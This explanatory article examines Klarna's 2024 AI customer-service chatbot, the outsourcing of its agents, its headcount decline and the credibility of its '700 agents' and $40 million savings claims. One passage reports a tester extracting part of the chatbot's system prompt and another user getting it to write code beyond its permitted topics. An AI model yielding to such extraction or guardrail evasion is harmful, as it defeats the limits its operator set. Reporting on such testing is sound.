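# Klarna's return to human customer service and its use as an example in 2026 reports on AI rehiring

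## Klarna and its customer-service workforce before 2024

Klarna is a Swedish bank and payments company. Its main product, "buy now, pay later", lets shoppers pay for goods over the weeks after purchase. In February 2024 the company announced that its AI assistant, a customer-service chatbot built on OpenAI models, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its co-founder and chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting had gone too far, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. In October and November 2026, Klarna was a leading example in press reports about employers that had replaced workers with AI and then wanted them back. How well it fits that description depends a good deal on who handled its customer service before the chatbot and who employed them.

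### What Klarna sells

Three students at the Stockholm School of Economics founded the company in 2005 under the name Kreditor. According to Kayman and Segal's *Klarna* (2025), Siemiatkowski had worked for a firm that lent to small businesses against their unpaid invoices, and he saw room for a middleman who would pay the shop at checkout and collect from the buyer after delivery. The business still works that way. When a shopper buys $100 of goods, Klarna runs a quick credit check and pays the merchant $97.30, keeping 2.7%, its average fee in 2024. The shopper then owes Klarna the full $100, due within 30 days or in four interest-free instalments two weeks apart. Shoppers can also spread a purchase over 3 to 36 months, at interest rates from zero to 35.99%.

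These debts are small, short-term and numerous. Klarna reported about 93 million active consumers and more than 675,000 merchants in 26 countries in its *Annual Report 2024*, with loans lasting roughly 40 days on average. Kayman and Segal put its volume at 2.9 million transactions a day. If one purchase in a hundred led to a question, Klarna would have 29,000 questions to answer each day.

Many of the questions arise because Klarna has already paid the merchant and the shopper owes Klarna, so a problem with an order is also a problem with a debt. Someone who has returned a pair of shoes wants the refund to reach Klarna before the next instalment is due, and someone whose parcel never came wants to dispute the charge. A tester for the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer asked Klarna's AI assistant what customers most often wanted (*Klarna's AI chatbot*, 2024). It listed making a payment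 or extending a due date, missing or faulty goods, unauthorised purchases, changes to personal details and questions about Klarna's policies. A chatbot's account of its own workload is weak evidence, since chatbots can make things up, but the list is about what one would expect from the business.

### How a chat service desk works

When a customer describes a problem in a chat, the agent looks up the purchase, finds the rule that applies, and either resolves the problem or passes it on. Support desks usually have first-level agents for routine questions with standard answers and better-trained staff for rare and complicated cases. When a chatbot answers first, the transfer of a chat to a human agent is called a *handoff*. In the newsletter's test, the assistant handed off quickly once the conversation moved away from shopping, and the tester concluded that it could replace most first-level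 support but little else.

Managers judge a desk by a handful of numbers, and Klarna later used all of them to make its case for the assistant.

*Resolution time* runs from the customer's first message until the problem is settled, including any waiting. A customer-service team can therefore shorten it by answering sooner, without anyone working faster.

A *repeat inquiry* is a customer's second contact about the same problem, which managers take as a sign that the first answer failed. But in TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment*, Wayne Williams suggested that a drop in repeat inquiries might partly come from people who did not want to deal with a chatbot.

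The *customer satisfaction score* is the average rating customers give after a contact with customer service. It covers only customers who leave a rating, and it can be fairly high even when a minority of conversations go very badly.

A *full-time equivalent* is the amount of work one full-time employee does, so two half-time agents count as one. If a machine takes over 700 full-time equivalents of work, the number of people who lose their jobs, if any, depends on how they shared the work and on what their employer does next.

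### The layoffs of 2022

Klarna cut about 700 of its own staff in 2022, for reasons unrelated to AI.

In June 2021 investors valued Klarna at $45.6 billion. As late as February 2022 it was discussing valuations as high as $60 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Klarna's Valuation Slashed by $39 Billion Amid Fintech Rout* (2022). On 23 May 2022 Siemiatkowski announced in a pre-recorded video that Klarna would cut about a tenth of its workforce. The BBC's *Klarna to cut 10% of staff as it warns of recession* (2022) puts this at around 700 of 7,000 people and reports that Klarna blamed rising prices, a change in consumer sentiment, the war in Ukraine and a likely recession.

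Klarna invited employees in Europe to leave and gave them ten days to decide, as current and former employees recounted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside the Layoffs at Klarna* (2022). "Layoff" is therefore a slightly loose word for what happened there. In Sweden, Klarna offered three months' severance to those with less than three years at the company and five months' to those with more.

Seven weeks after the announcement, on 11 July, Klarna raised $800 million at a valuation of $6.7 billion, 85% below the peak. It made a smaller round of job cuts in September and lost about $1 billion that year. Its valuation was still far below the peak in September 2025, when Klarna was preparing to list its shares and Fortune (2025) reported an expected valuation of $14 billion.

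OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after both rounds of cuts, and Klarna's assistant did not go live until early 2024. The cuts are easily confused with the later "700 agents" because the company and the number are the same. Klarna denied a link almost immediately, telling Fast Company in a statement that TechRadar reprinted that the new figure was "in no way connected to the workforce reductions in May 2022". The earlier figure counts people who left Klarna's payroll, while the later one expresses a volume of chat work that employees of other companies had been doing.

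In a 2024 CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had cut around 800 people in 2022, none of them customer service agents. That figure makes sense if it combines the May and September cuts. Departing employees had compiled a public list of their names and roles. When the start-up news site Sifted reviewed it, the list had 497 roles, including 90 in recruitment, 89 in tech, 82 in business development and operations, and 41 in marketing. Sifted's breakdown has no customer-service group, but the list was voluntary and the categories do not account for well over a hundred of the roles. The list is therefore consistent with Siemiatkowski's statement but does not prove it.

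### Who employed the agents

"Klarna does not employ customer service agents ourselves," Siemiatkowski told CBS News in the same interview. He said the company used large outside providers and that the agents "are not employees". Klarna had needed 3,000 of these outsourced agents on average, he said, and needed a little more than 2,000 with the assistant running.

This seems right for 2024, but it would have been wrong a year earlier, when Klarna still had its own customer-service team. The company outsourced that team in stages during 2023.

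That summer the company offered to transfer 250 service employees in Sweden and Germany, on equal terms, to Foundever, a Miami-based contractor that runs call centres around the world. Anyone who declined would lose their old role. Klarna told Sifted (2023) that most of its service team would stay and that it had no plans to transfer employees in other markets.

The assurance did not last through the autumn. In *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Notice for Klarna, Inc*, Town (2023), writing for Klarna's personnel department, told the Ohio authorities on 23 October that the company was outsourcing customer service, partner operations, fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering work. US law requires such notices before large layoffs. This one covered 102 employees, nearly all of them in Columbus, whose jobs at Klarna would end on 23 December or in the two weeks after. Klarna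 expected the contractor to offer them jobs. The Ohio jobs were a small part of the plan. A company spokesperson told Payments Dive that about 500 jobs in ten countries, mainly in customer service and case handling, would go to Foundever and the consulting firm Accenture, and that people would keep their roles, salaries and teams. It is unclear from the reporting whether the 500 include the 250 from the summer.

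Klarna had an in-house team, but it was always the smaller part of the customer-service operation. Even if every transferred employee had been a service agent, they would have made up at most a quarter of the 3,000 Siemiatkowski counted.

The typical customer-service agent for Klarna already worked for another company, and might live in a different country from both Klarna and the customer. Foundever, for instance, has advertised for Swedish speakers to serve Klarna's customers from its office in Larnaca, Cyprus, offering a fixed monthly salary, a bonus and a relocation package that includes the flight. About 600 people work at the office, serving customers in several northern European languages.

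Under this arrangement, if Klarna needs fewer outsourced agents, it buys less service from its contractors, and any job losses show up in their headcount rather than its own. In a February 2024 social media post reproduced by The Pragmatic Engineer, Siemiatkowski argued that the contractors employed 200,000 people between them and would move the agents to other clients. That is plausible for firms of that size, but he was predicting what other companies would do and offered no evidence that it had happened. Some of the outsourced agents whose work the assistant took over in early 2024 may also have been Klarna employees only months before.

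The people Klarna began recruiting in 2025 belong to neither group. They log in from home and work when it suits them, in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber-type of setup". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he hoped they would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" still working through contractors. He later said, in remarks reported by CX Dive, that some of the recruits were enthusiastic Klarna customers earning extra money.

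Klarna's service costs were also falling before the assistant arrived. According to figures from the prospectus for its share listing, reported in Fintech Takes (2025), spending on customer service and operations fell 16%, from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, and then 15%, to $203 million, in 2024, the assistant's first year. The chatbot may still have saved money, since the earlier savings might have run out, but it is hard to credit AI with the whole decline. Outsourcing does not obviously explain the 2023 drop either, because most of the transfers came late that year.

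### OpenAI and the hiring freeze

Klarna first worked with OpenAI on a shopping tool. Siemiatkowski had approached OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, through an investor they shared, and told him, "I want Klarna to be your favorite guinea pig." On 23 March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced plugins, tools that let ChatGPT fetch current information or use other companies' services. Klarna (2023) announced one of the first plugins the same day. Users who asked ChatGPT for shopping advice would get product suggestions with links to Klarna's price-comparison tool. Klarna later brought AI into customer service in steps. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had given its service agents and other staff an AI "co-pilot" to speed up their work before any chatbot spoke to customers on its own.

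By then Klarna had also stopped hiring. Accounts date the freeze anywhere from September to December 2023, mostly because some confuse its start with the day it became public. On 4 December, TNW's *Klarna freezes hiring, citing AI 'productivity gains'* (2023) quoted Siemiatkowski telling the Telegraph, "We're not currently hiring at all, apart from engineers." The freeze was already under way. A Bloomberg report of 12 December 2024, which ran as Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024), then led many readers to date the freeze to December, though "a year ago" is a round figure. Siemiatkowski himself gave earlier months. He told CBS News that recruiting had stopped in October, and Mukherjee, in *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount*, a Reuters report from August 2024, quoted him as saying that Klarna had not hired since September.

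The hiring freeze began in September or October 2023 and became public in December. Siemiatkowski has given both months as the start, and no available record shows which is correct. Klarna may have stopped hiring one department at a time, as it did during a separate freeze in spring 2022, before the layoffs.

He told the Telegraph, in remarks that Vice also reported, that AI tools meant Klarna needed fewer people for the same work, so "let's not recruit now, let's see how this plays out". The company would shrink by not replacing people who left. TNW reported that Klarna planned no layoffs, but the Columbus employees' jobs at Klarna were due to end 19 days later.

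The outsourcing also makes the 2023 fall in headcount harder to interpret. Banking Dive, citing the prospectus, reported 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 and 4,352 a year later, a fall of 1,175. The roughly 500 jobs that went to Foundever and Accenture would account for more than two fifths of that fall if all of those employees had left Klarna's payroll by the end of 2023. A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that AI did not directly explain the shrinking headcount in 2023 but was now a factor in recruitment decisions.

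## The February 2024 claim that AI did the work of 700 agents

Klarna's AI assistant went live in late January 2024, a few months into the hiring freeze. On 27 February, Klarna announced the assistant's first-month results in a press release, which is reproduced in full in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*.

The assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Customers rated it on par with human agents. Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers settled their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11. It was available 24 hours a day in 23 markets and more than 35 languages. Klarna expected it to improve profit by $40 million in 2024.

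All of these figures came from Klarna. OpenAI's customer page on the company repeats the list word for word and adds no data, and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, contributed a quotation to the release. This repetition is not good confirmation, because suppliers' pages may be wrong. *How Klarna's AI assistant redefined customer support at scale* (2025), from the software company LangChain, another supplier, put the assistant's total at 2.5 million conversations "to date" a year after launch. That can't be right if the first month alone had 2.3 million. Payment Expert (2024) had already reported more than four million customers using the assistant in its story on Klarna's first-quarter results.

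Klarna did not define its terms in the release, so it is unclear whether a chat that the assistant began and a person finished counts among the 2.3 million, or which earlier period the 11 minutes came from. Klarna also called the assistant "more accurate in errand resolution", but its only evidence was the drop in repeat inquiries, and easy questions probably lead to fewer repeat inquiries whoever answers them. In *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, Hogg (2024) told Fortune's readers that the chatbot "apparently makes fewer errors" than people, which is a stronger claim than the drop in repeat inquiries can support.

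Siemiatkowski said he published the figures to make politicians think about what AI would do to jobs. Klarna also had a commercial reason to publish them, though neither motive makes the figures wrong. According to Hogg, it was reportedly talking to American banks about listing its shares at a valuation of $20 billion, and a company preparing to list has an incentive to show investors that its costs are falling.

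### From a dispute tool to a chatbot

Siemiatkowski gave his fullest account of the project later in 2024, in Sequoia Capital's interview *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*. The interviewers were friendly, since the investment firm owned shares in both Klarna and OpenAI, but he was fairly specific.

The work began with disputes between shoppers and merchants. If a shopper hasn't received a parcel but the merchant insists it was sent, Klarna has to collect evidence from both and decide who bears the cost. These cases involve a lot of email, and Klarna had always had a backlog of them. One team built an AI co-pilot that gathered the relevant information and helped staff decide cases faster. The team had a version to demonstrate within two months. About two months later, it posted internally that it had run out of cases and wanted more.

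Klarna then asked the same team to try having the AI answer customers directly. The company's rule was that customers should always know whether they were talking to AI, but a bug during testing hid this from customers in a few thousand conversations. Klarna's staff read the transcripts, and Siemiatkowski said the AI had done "a heck of a good job". The test was close to a blind trial, because customers who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot couldn't be prejudiced against it. Siemiatkowski gave no ratings from those conversations and no comparison with human agents over the same period.

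Siemiatkowski wrote in a Twitter reply that deploying the assistant cost "about $2 to $3 million", according to HubSpot's *What Klarna's AI Assistant Accomplished*.

### How the assistant handles a request

Siemiatkowski would not describe the system in full because he considered it a competitive advantage. His remarks, LangChain's description and outside testing still make the main steps fairly clear.

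A customer opens a chat in the Klarna app to ask a general question or one about a particular purchase. Suppose she has returned a pair of shoes, but the app still shows an instalment due on Friday. She types out the problem in her own words and her own language.

The software first identifies the type of problem. LangChain, whose tools Klarna used for this, describes a system that routes each request by task and adjusts the prompt, the text a language model receives before it replies, to the situation. A prompt about returns can leave out Klarna's material on fraud or lost passwords, which makes the reply faster and cheaper. LangChain published its description in February 2025, so the version that went live a year earlier may have been simpler.

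Next the system needs Klarna's rule on returns. Siemiatkowski said the team behind the dispute tool had built what people now call *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. In this method, software searches a company's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The language model then writes its answer from those passages, so it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

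The AI therefore relies on documents for what it knows about Klarna. Siemiatkowski compared it to an employee who turns up every morning having forgotten everything about the company. Such an employee needs a manual complete enough for a stranger to follow, however slowly, to the right answer. Some of Klarna's manuals were far less complete than this. Human agents could partly fill the gaps with what they had learned in training, but a language model couldn't, so Klarna improved the instructions.

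The human agents then had better instructions too, and Siemiatkowski said that their service improved as a result. Some of the 25% fall in repeat inquiries after the launch might therefore have come from clearer manuals, which Klarna could have written without buying any AI.

The system also adds details of the customer's order, which for the returned shoes would include the shop, the price and the date of purchase. The model then writes a reply, and the chat can go one of three ways. The assistant may answer the question, for instance by explaining how long a refund takes to arrive and what happens to the instalment in the meantime. It may carry out a task. In the release, Klarna listed refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes and incorrect invoices among the things the assistant could manage, but didn't specify how many it completed by itself. Or the assistant may hand the chat to a human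 agent, which also happens when a customer asks for one.

Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that about 30% of customers did not use the chatbot, most often because the first word they typed was "Agent". He blamed a decade of terrible chatbots at airlines and other companies, and expected the share to fall as people found that Klarna's worked. He also said there was "no chance" of human agents going away soon, since some customers would always prefer a person and the assistant did not handle complex questions well.

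### Gergely Orosz's test

Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, tried the assistant the day after the announcement and complained that few people sharing the news had done the same. IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago* quotes his first assessment, posted on X, in which he found the assistant "underwhelming" and wrote that it "acts basically as a filter to get to customer support".

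Orosz's longer article, published on 29 February, was more favourable. He had bought something through Klarna and asked the assistant about the purchase. Its answers always came within 20 seconds and mostly repeated or summarised Klarna's documentation, with the price, merchant and purchase date added. Orosz is a native speaker of Hungarian, which few companies support, and the assistant's Hungarian grammar was as good as a person's. The content was a direct translation of its English answers.

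He then spent 15 minutes trying unsuccessfully to make the assistant say something false. He guessed that Klarna checked each draft reply against a list of permitted topics and required the assistant to repeat policy word for word. He also got it to reveal part of its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. That part included topics the assistant was supposed to avoid. The protections did not stop another user, Colin Fraser, from getting the assistant to write computer code.

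According to The Pragmatic Engineer, the assistant passed on to a human anything that needed more than standard information and a few order details. Orosz saw it explain things but did not report seeing it issue a refund or change a payment date. The evidence that it could do so comes from Klarna and its suppliers. Orosz tested it as one customer with one purchase, so his account is good evidence of how the assistant behaved but not of how often it solved people's problems. An undated test by Arklex, which sells software for testing chatbots, had similar findings. In *Testing Klarna's Chatbot with a Web Agent*, Yao judged the assistant competent on policy questions but inclined to overstate things in short conversations.

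Orosz did not think any of this was revolutionary. An engineer who had worked at Citibank around 2008 told him that the bank automated 95% of its telephone support requests over two years and closed a call centre of 7,000 people in Mexico. The bank later found that the system annoyed customers and began connecting the most valuable ones straight to a person. Orosz argued that Klarna could have automated its simple questions years earlier without a language model but had not made it a priority. He is probably right about the simplest questions, but Klarna's assistant also impressed him by reading a complaint in Hungarian and replying with the date of the purchase, which a telephone menu cannot do.

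### Two-thirds of the chats, under a quarter of the labour

The figures in the release look inconsistent at first. If each of the 2.3 million chats would have taken a human agent 11 minutes of undivided work, together they would have taken about 422,000 hours. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, or four 40-hour weeks with no holidays or training, that is the work of roughly 2,600 agents, compared with the 700 Klarna claimed.

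At 160 hours each, 700 agents work 112,000 hours a month. That is about 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats, so an agent would have to finish about 20 chats an hour, all day.

The most likely explanation is that the 11-minute resolution time included waiting. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that Klarna's agents often handled several chats at once. He had done the same when he tried the job himself, because customers can be slow to reply. An agent handling four 11-minute chats at once spends an average of 2.75 minutes on each, close to the 2.9 minutes that Klarna's figure implies. In the same interview, Siemiatkowski gave the human average as about 14 minutes, which would require nearly five chats at a time to match that figure.

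The estimate of four or five chats at once, without a break, may be too high because the assistant got the easier questions. The 11-minute average presumably covers all the cases human agents used to handle, including those that took an hour. If the assistant's chats had typically taken 6 minutes, an agent would need to run only two at a time to average 3 minutes of work on each. Chats that the assistant began and a person finished may have lowered the number further, if Klarna counted them among the 2.3 million but credited the assistant with only part of the work.

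So 700 is believable, and even modest next to 2,600. However, Klarna has not explained how it calculated the figure, and several quite different combinations of waiting, parallel chats and easy questions would produce it.

Siemiatkowski attributed the fall from 11 minutes to 2 to the assistant replying instantly, whereas a human agent would be busy with someone else. This is a real improvement for customers, though the two averages probably cover different mixes of questions.

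The assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats but did only 23% of the labour, the equivalent of 700 of the 3,000 agents Klarna had needed before the launch.

If 2.3 million chats were two-thirds of the total, Klarna had about 3.45 million a month, or four to five for every hundred purchases. That left 1.15 million for people. If the remaining 2,300 agents spent all their time on these, they would have 19 minutes for each, more than six times the 2.9 minutes for a chat that went to the assistant. The true gap is probably smaller, because some agents must have been handling disputes and email. But it fits Orosz's observation that the assistant dealt with the quick questions and left the slow ones to people.

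Orosz instead took 700 to mean the number of agents at work at any moment. He multiplied by three, because covering a day takes three eight-hour shifts, and got 2,100 jobs. That is close to two-thirds of 3,000, so it seemed to confirm the share of chats. The match is a coincidence, because on his reading Klarna would have needed only 900 agents after the launch, while Siemiatkowski told CBS News that it needed more than 2,000. Two-thirds of the chats would equal two-thirds of the jobs only if every chat took the same amount of work, and Orosz's own test is a good reason to think they didn't.

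### The $40 million

Dividing $40 million by 700 gives about $57,000 per full-time agent per year. This would be what Klarna paid a contractor for each agent, including supervisors, offices and the contractor's profit, so the agent would have earned a good deal less. Dividing by Orosz's count of 2,100 jobs instead would give about $19,000 per job.

The higher figure fits Klarna's accounts better, though not decisively. At $57,000 each, 3,000 agents would cost $171 million a year, which is within the $240 million Klarna spent on customer service and operations in 2023. At $19,000 each, they would cost $57 million, so more than three-quarters of the spending would have gone to something else. That is possible, because the published total does not separate agents from other operations.

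The saving per chat is small. At its first month's pace, the assistant would handle 27.6 million chats in a year, so a saving of $40 million would come to about $1.45 per chat.

Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted to pay its customer-service contractors in 2024 and the lower amount it expected to pay with the assistant running. A growing company might well budget for more chats than it had the year before, so part of the saving could be money Klarna had planned to spend but had never spent in the past. An improvement in profit should also account for what the assistant costs to run, but he described only the payments to contractors and did not mention OpenAI's fees. Subtracting the $2 to $3 million for deployment would make little difference.

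By the end of May, Payment Expert was reporting the forecast as a result, writing that the assistant had "delivered annual savings of $40m" when it had been running for about four months. Klarna later put the saving at more than $39 million in its prospectus, which became public in March 2025, according to American Banker's *Klarna files for long-awaited U.S. IPO*.

Yet Klarna's total spending on customer service and operations fell by only $37 million in 2024, according to prospectus figures in Fintech Takes. The saving could be larger than that fall if Klarna measured it against a budget that allowed for growth, or if other costs under the same heading rose. But outsiders can't check this without seeing the budget.

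### Teleperformance's shares

On 28 February, shares in Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres for other businesses, fell by as much as 29.3% to €94.28, their lowest price since December 2016. Masoni, Hamel and Turpin (2024) reported for Reuters that two traders and an analyst at Midcap Partners linked the fall to Klarna's statement. By 14:15 GMT the shares were down 19%.

Other reports give smaller losses, mostly because they measure at different times. The French call-centre trade magazine En-Contact reported in *Klarna, AI and the Teleperformance share price. A festival of fake news* (2024) that Teleperformance fell 14% on the day, probably measured at the close, and that its competitor Concentrix + Webhelp fell 11%. The magazine called Klarna's release "implausible" and asked why analysts and journalists were so lazy. It also called the assistant a "callbot", although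 Klarna's figures were about chats, not telephone calls.

Reuters did not report that Teleperformance worked for Klarna, and 700 agents would be a small loss for a contractor of that size. The more obvious fear was that all its other clients would follow Klarna's example. The two-thirds figure was alarming for call-centre companies, but they sell labour, and Klarna's need for labour had fallen by less than a quarter. Investors could have calculated this that week from the figure of 3,000 agents that Siemiatkowski gave in a post on X.

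Teleperformance replied that its current business "in no way" reflected such negative conclusions, and that it already used AI in the services it sold. In 2023 it had announced that it would automate 20% to 30% of its activities within three years, but it later played this down because clients had shown limited interest. The reply only partly reassured investors, and the shares were still down 16.5% when trading closed in Paris on 4 March (Fisher, 2024, *Teleperformance Shares Plunge to a 7-Year-Low Amidst AI Fears*).

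## 2024 to early 2025: a shrinking workforce and larger claims

In the year after the February 2024 announcement, Klarna's claims about AI grew from one chatbot to the whole company. By May 2024, more than 87% of its employees were using generative AI at work, according to CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off*, and Payments Dive reported 96% by August. Klarna said AI was saving it about $10 million a year in marketing, according to Burleigh (2025) in *Klarna’s CEO warns AI is already capable of doing any human job*. Its lawyers needed about 10 minutes for a standard contract that used to take an hour, according to a New York Times article quoted in economist Joshua Gans's *do we want a faster human*.

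The adoption figures are less impressive than they look because they count anyone who used AI in some way. Klarna's internal assistant, Kiki, answered around 2,000 inquiries a day, or about one for every two of the company's roughly 4,000 employees at the time, though employees also had other AI tools.

### The headcount

Klarna's workforce was shrinking throughout this period.

| Date | Headcount | Source |
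|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 5,527 | Prospectus, in Payments Dive |
| August 2023 | about 5,000 | Siemiatkowski, in Mukherjee |
| End of 2023 | 4,352 | Prospectus, in Payments Dive |
| August 2024 | about 3,800 | Siemiatkowski, in Mukherjee |
| December 2024 | about 3,500 | Siemiatkowski, in Fortune |
| End of 2024 | 3,422 | Prospectus, in Payments Dive |

The year-end figures count full-time employees. The others are round numbers from interviews, and in August 2024 Siemiatkowski referred to "active positions", which may not be quite the same as full-time employees. Still, the figures are fairly consistent.

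He also had a lower number in mind, telling the Financial Times in August 2024, "Internally, we speak directionally about 2,000" (quoted in Hogg, 2024, *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*). He would not set a deadline, and Hogg understood that Klarna had no plans for layoffs to get there sooner. Hogg gives 5,000 as the company's peak headcount, but Klarna had about 7,000 employees before the 2022 layoffs.

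### Shrinking by 20% a year without layoffs

Siemiatkowski explained the method to Bloomberg Television in December. "People stay about five years - so 20% leave every year," he said, as quoted in ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive*. Companies normally hire to replace people lost through this natural attrition.

A company of 1,000 people with 20% annual attrition loses 200 in a year and has to hire 200 to stay the same size. If it stops hiring, it has 800 people after one year, 640 after two and 512 after three, so it has lost nearly half its workforce without dismissing anyone. The yearly loss falls from 200 to 160 to 128 because it is always a fifth of the remaining staff.

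Klarna had 4,352 employees at the start of 2024 and 3,422 at the end, a drop of 930. Attrition at the 20% rate Siemiatkowski gave, with no hiring, would explain 870 of those lost jobs. Slightly higher attrition could explain the other 60, as could the October 2024 sale of Klarna Checkout, a payment business, if some employees went with it.

At the same rate, Klarna would shrink from 3,422 employees to 2,000 in about two years and five months, or around the spring of 2027. FXC Intelligence's *Klarna on track to halve its workforce with AI* projected that Klarna would get there by the end of 2025, which would have required losing 42% of its employees in a single year. That date fits a loss of 1,200 people every year, as in the year to August 2024, but the number who leave through attrition tends to fall as the workforce shrinks.

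The freeze never covered engineers, and Siemiatkowski told Reuters in August 2024 that Klarna would recruit nobody else "for a significant time". Klarna could therefore advertise engineering jobs during the freeze without contradicting him, although Fortune's headline that it had "stopped all hiring" was too strong. Headcount is better evidence of how much Klarna hired than its job advertisements are. If Klarna had hired 200 people in 2024, 1,130 must have left for the total to fall by 930, an attrition rate of 26%. Hiring many more would have required a rate well above any Siemiatkowski mentioned. In May 2025 he put it at 15% to 20%, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*.

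Klarna promised its remaining employees part of the savings from a smaller workforce, so its wage bill would not fall in proportion to its headcount. If a company goes from 1,000 employees to 800 and raises everyone's pay by 10%, its wage bill falls by 12%, not 20%. Siemiatkowski said this arrangement had employees "rallying" to use AI, since it affected their own pay.

### How much of the fall was due to AI

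People leave companies with or without AI, so AI can only have affected Klarna's decision not to replace them. Klarna also had other reasons for that decision, having lost about $1 billion in 2022. Hogg points out that many technology companies were cutting staff at the time because they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

The timing also fits poorly with the AI explanation. Klarna's workforce fell by 21% in both 2023 and 2024, but the assistant went live only after 2023 had ended. CX Network nevertheless presented the whole decline as an example of AI replacing workers. Klarna encouraged this reading in its prospectus, which attributed the reduction to a decision to cut headcount and become more efficient "by leveraging AI in our business". Its spokesperson had not directly credited AI with the 2023 fall.

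Outsourcing probably explains much of the fall in Klarna's headcount from 5,000 to 3,800. Siemiatkowski told Reuters that almost all of the fall had come from attrition, and The Independent's *Buy now, pay later company plans to nearly halve workforce* reported that none of it had come from redundancies. But the same period includes the transfers to Foundever and Accenture. The headcount fell by roughly 650 between August and December 2023. Attrition of 20% a year would have removed only about 360 people in those four months, even if Klarna had hired nobody. The transfers, about 500 in all, would be more than enough to account for the other 290.

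Since the customer-service agents were outsourced, Klarna's own workforce would have been the same size even if the chatbot had failed completely.

In its first-half results on 27 August, Klarna (2024) used a different measure, average revenue per employee. It had risen by 73% in a year, from SEK 4.0 million to SEK 7.0 million (about $690,000), and the company credited AI with making each employee more efficient. Some of the rise came from growth, since first-half revenue was up 27%. Outsourcing also raises the figure. If a company with 100 employees transfers 20 of them to a contractor, its revenue per employee rises by 25% although the same people are doing the same work.

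Higher interest income also made Klarna's employees look more productive. The blog post *Klarna is a Swedish verb that translates to ‘clearing up’* made this point about similar figures in the company's prospectus. According to its annual report, Klarna's net operating income was SEK 5 billion higher in 2024 than in 2023, and SEK 1.5 billion of the increase was interest income. Its interest costs also rose by SEK 1.5 billion, so the extra interest income did not make the company any richer.

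### "All of the jobs"

Siemiatkowski said in the same Bloomberg Television interview, on 12 December 2024, that AI "can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do", and that the only question was how people applied it.

The remark dates from December 2024. Some accounts date it to February 2025, probably because Burleigh's article in Fortune appeared on 3 February and does not date the interview. Burleigh also quotes remarks about pay that Bloomberg had published on 12 December. Thomson (2024), in *Klarna CEO Stops Hiring*, had the "all of the jobs" quotation in a headline on 19 December, and Siemiatkowski was explaining it on X on 5 January.

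Siemiatkowski's explanation on X considerably weakened the claim. *‘Not Necessarily Super Excited About This’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he wrote that AI was capable of replacing jobs but needed more research and development to do so. That is closer to a forecast than to a description of what AI could do in 2024. Earlier that year he had told Sequoia Capital that he was "much less impressed" by AI's writing than by its images, because language models tend towards the average and "creativity is not the average". His own company also fell short of what he had claimed, as only about 200 of Klarna's 3,500 employees, or roughly 6%, used AI for their core work.

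The New York Times called his view one that "goes far beyond what most experts claim". Gans thought that replacing a company's entire staff with AI agents was a pipe dream. The agents would need guidance and monitoring, as people do, and more agents would need more management. Gans's argument is compatible with a Klarna of 2,000 people, as long as enough of them manage the AI, but it is harder to reconcile with AI doing every job.

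Two weeks before the interview, an AI-generated version of Klarna's chief executive, Siemiatkowski, presented the company's third-quarter results in a video that its chief marketing officer posted on LinkedIn. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg he had done it to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. "Let's replace our jobs first," he said, meaning those of chief executives and bankers.

The video was out by 28 November 2024, when IR Magazine's *Would you ever put an AI-generated version of your CEO in front* (2024) discussed it, although Entrepreneur dates it to December and Xataka On's *This Is Klarna’s Sebastian Siemiatkowski* describes it as presenting results for 2023. IR Magazine found the likeness good, the manner slightly off-putting and the sign-off flat. It suggested that investor-relations teams might take more notice once such a figure could answer investors' questions accurately.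 The video lasted 1 minute and 22 seconds and showed only that software could deliver a prepared announcement.

### The figures in the prospectus

Klarna confidentially submitted draft listing documents in November 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and announced its public filing on 14 March 2025 (Klarna, 2025). A prospectus sets out a company's finances and risks for potential investors. US law makes companies liable for false statements in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than remarks in an interview.

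By then Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 full-time agents, up from 700. The value of purchases made through Klarna grew by about 14% in 2024, roughly the same as this increase, so the assistant may have been handling about the same share of a larger workload. Klarna said the assistant saved it $39 million in 2024.

Martin Peers of The Information called the savings "pitifully small" for a company that had talked about AI more loudly than almost any other. He listed three other savings from the prospectus: $2.6 million on marketing suppliers and $2.5 million from "AI-powered marketing", both in the first quarter of 2024, and $4.8 million over the year from a tool that automated an engineering task. Klarna's total expenses that year were $2.9 billion.

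The $39 million is 1.3% of those expenses. With the other savings, the total is about $49 million, or 1.7%. If the marketing savings continued at the same pace all year, the total would be about $64 million, or 2.2%.

Customer service is only one of Klarna's expenses. New Constructs (2025), an investment research firm, also lists payment processing, credit losses, the cost of borrowing money to lend, technology, and marketing. Customer service and operations cost $203 million in 2024, about 7% of total expenses. If they would have cost $242 million without the assistant, it reduced this expense by 16% in its first year.

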